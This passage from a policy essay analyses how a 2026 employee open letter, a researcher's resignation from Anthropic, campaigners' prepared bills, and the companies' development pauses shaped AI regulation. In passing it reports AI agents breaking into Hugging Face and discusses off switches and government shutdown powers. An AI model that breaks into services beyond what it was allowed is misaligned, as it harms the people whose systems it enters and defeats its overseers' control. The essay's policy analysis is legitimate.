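The letter was unusual because people with power over the companies signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed by that evening. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

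The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. That is little time to gather more than 1,100 signatures and the support of rival companies, so the organizers may have started earlier. The argument in the letter is older than the break-in, which the text does not mention. Anthropic had written about the letter's main subject, automated AI research, in June. The break-in probably made people more willing to sign.

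Two of Mowshowitz's readers disagreed about what such a letter can do. One thought employees' letters work only when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. This reader recalled that physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little political influence. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought credible public statements give officials political cover for measures they would not otherwise risk. Trump's dismissal of guardrails in September supports the first reader's view in the case of the White House.

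Coxon had more effect on the public. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile in Hindustan Times, says he "lit a match to a growing pile of concerning developments". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Four days later Amodei published his essay, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed it.

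Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But he had called for a way to pause in June and signed the letter in July, so the resignation can hardly have given him the idea. It may have affected when he published the essay, and it probably made his rivals quicker to agree, since by then people were asking them about it. Coxon had written that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack made agreements between American companies more feasible, so the insiders were partly passing on what they had learned from the incidents.

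### The campaigners and their groundwork

Campaigners helped at several points. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, gave *Pacing the Frontier* organizational support. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was among the first to share Coxon's post, along with Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now writes scenarios of AI development.

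The wider movement also influenced Coxon, but mostly through things it did before the turn to advocacy. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later joined a circle of London rationalists, where AI risk was a common subject. In 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, one of Dustin Moskovitz's foundations, according to Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026). If the movement deserves credit for Coxon, some of it belongs to books and scholarships, which competed with campaigns for money. That is a small point against claim (C), that campaigning was worth more than research.

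Malo Bourgon predicted in 2024 that policies prepared in advance would matter once a disaster frightened lawmakers. The break-in was far milder than the disaster he had in mind, but it is a partial test of his prediction.

| In place before July 2026 | Use afterwards | How clear the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft bill, June | The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July | Clear: the same authors |
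| The shutdown clause that ControlAI helped draft, March | A similar power proposed in the House of Lords by September | Fairly clear: the same bill and much the same idea |
| ControlAI's 125 signatories, by May | The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, 11 September | Likely, though it is unclear how many signed both |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 | Its warning about losing control, which Burnham cited | Clear: Burnham named it |
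| MIRI's "off switch" (2024) and the shutdown rule in California's SB 1047 (2024) | The AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Possible: the same idea, but no public record of borrowed text |
| MIRI's draft international agreement, November 2025 | Bourgon offered MIRI's research to readers of the employees' letter | No government has adopted it |
| The Center for AI Policy's model bill and 406 meetings | None visible | It had closed in 2025 |

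Lieu was worried about extinction before the attack, and his bill came only a week after Hugging Face first reported it. Few offices can write a bipartisan bill that quickly from scratch, so he and Moran had probably been working on the idea already.

Other measures had no obvious earlier draft. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's ban on superintelligence came two months after the break-in, and the outline of the SAFE AI Act came in November. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) made another new request in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. They called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" and asked the companies for a jointly negotiated framework that third parties could verify, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. They added that this should not replace government action. Nine days later Amodei proposed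 putting outside evaluators inside companies and coordination between the companies. He may have taken note of the legislators, or they may all have drawn on ideas that were already circulating.

Bourgon's prediction was partly right. People with a draft or a list of sympathetic politicians acted within days or weeks, and campaigners had supplied some of these drafts and lists. None of the prepared texts had become law by early December, and MIRI's agreement, the most ambitious, was the least used. The campaigns explain some of the terms politicians used but little of the companies' behaviour, since Altman and Amodei both gave other reasons for their delays.

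### The charge of orchestration

Some critics think the campaigners did far more than this. The Stanford Review accuses effective altruists of manipulating the break-in, the letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement for doing as much good as possible, and many donors to AI safety belong to it. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made a similar argument about Coxon. *Follow the Power*, by amuseonx, supports his argument with dates and grant records.

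The Review says the signatories asked the government to slow development, but in the letter they asked only for the means to do so later. It also says the letter had 1,300 signatures on 28 July, when it had 1,134. The organizational support from Encode and Guidelight was public, and the Review quotes the acknowledgement. The Review does not mention Altman's statement that OpenAI helped with the wording. OpenAI's help is hard to reconcile with a plot by effective altruists, because its president was then the best-known donor to the super PAC opposing regulation.

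The Review also calls the break-in a "standalone" incident, though Anthropic had disclosed three breaches of its own. Its timeline starts on 21 July, so it leaves out Anthropic's June call for a pause option and the government's restrictions on new models. This makes the campaign look sudden, but events from April onward show that companies and officials were already alarmed.

The evidence about Coxon's publicity is stronger. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, so he had clearly arranged the interview in advance. Three advocates shared the post within about 15 minutes, and a grant officer at Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving shared it within half an hour. According to amuseonx, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants of $516,000 to Encode and more than $2 million to Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in 2025.

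A later report, Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, summarizes an investigation by the news site Pirate Wires. Citing two unnamed people and an email, Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. The firm has advised MIRI and worked for Eliezer Yudkowsky, but it has also worked for Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI's present harms. The shared adviser is weak evidence that MIRI was involved in the resignation.

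Coxon had answered "Not at all" when a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties. He told the Wall Street Journal that he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. The answers are compatible if he thought the presenter was asking only about his decision to resign, but viewers would have taken the question to include the publicity. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately replied to Pirate Wires. Goertzel, who works on AI himself, thinks Coxon's fear is sincere and the launch was carefully staged (*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, 2026).

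Critics have produced no evidence that somebody planned the whole sequence, such as a message urging Coxon to resign on a particular date or notes showing that Amodei and the organizers had agreed when to publish. amuseonx concedes that "No document shows Tallinn directing a post". Shared donors give readers a reason to ask how independent the groups are, but advocacy groups exist to organize, and Encode did it openly. Coxon's answer on Fox News is the only thing in this record that looks like concealment.

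### Whether to trust the companies

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance, worries more about the companies than about the campaigners. In its *Statement* (2026), released two days after Amodei's essay, director Evan Greer wrote, "We can’t really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say." She still wanted people to take the danger seriously and Congress to regulate strictly, but with advice from independent experts and affected communities. She feared that rules written by the companies would undermine open source models and entrench the largest firms.

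Some facts support her view. White reports that Anthropic chose not to submit its latest Mythos model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, just as Amodei was calling for more outside scrutiny. Amodei's November essay appeared two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. On the other side, Willison quotes the company's statement that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (models that anyone can download and run). Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

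Greer also avoids the mistake of dismissing the danger because the companies may be exaggerating it for profit. Regulators should discount the companies' claims if they are, but the agents did break into Hugging Face, and METR checked the record independently. Regulators should consider the companies' motives most when the companies propose the remedy.

### A delay of weeks

Anthropic's delay in November was much more limited than the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. It applied only to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for one new system. It was to last at least six weeks and could end whenever Anthropic was satisfied. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September he had suggested gaining much more time, an extra year or two, before models reached critical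 levels of capability.

The close race that makes a six-week delay damaging to a company also limits what the delay can achieve. If a company two months ahead of its nearest rival delays its next model by six weeks, a model that capable arrives six weeks later. If it delays by six months, the rival releases one first, and the world gains only two months. A company acting alone can slow the frontier by no more than its lead, which is why Anthropic wants the other companies to agree to slow down and MIRI wants governments to compel them to.

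OpenAI's pauses covered more of its work and were closer to the pause campaigners demanded in 2023, since OpenAI meant to resume only once it had better safeguards. But OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough, and no outsider controlled either company's schedule, so these delays fell short of an actual halt.

When the employees' letter appeared, Nate Soares, giving MIRI's view, welcomed it as progress but thought it was "still softpedaling". He would have written that society may need to be able to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but thought that the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. The signatories disagreed about stopping. One at OpenAI wrote that he was not in favour of it and would fight against a permanent pause, while a colleague thought that the world might urgently need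 an indefinite ban.

Amodei's November proposals help MIRI with its intermediate aim. He wanted the government to be able to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. That power is close to an off switch and would apply inside the laboratory, where the July accident began. He also asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Altman and Brockman wrote on the same day that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Their limit assumes that companies will build some form of superintelligence, which MIRI wants to prevent.

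The proposals also conflict over China. Amodei would start with companies in democratic countries and extend the arrangement later, while MIRI's draft agreement needs China as a leading member from the beginning. Amodei also backed three bills to tighten controls on chip technology, including one that would ban selling China some of Nvidia's more advanced chips for 18 months. Export controls might give American negotiators something to trade, but they might also convince Beijing that pacing is a way to keep it behind. In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had already called the American warnings "fearmongering".

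After the insiders' warnings, others still asked for stronger measures. More than 70 British politicians requested a ban on superintelligence three days after Coxon resigned, and Sanders introduced his American version eleven days after Amodei's essay. An opinion piece in The Jakarta Post argued that officials could no longer easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry. Both governments chose milder measures. Burnham's four guardrails are much closer to Amodei's programme than to MIRI's, and the White House accord relies on auditors the companies agreed to. Neither government's plans went further than the companies' own proposals, and Washington's fell well short of them.
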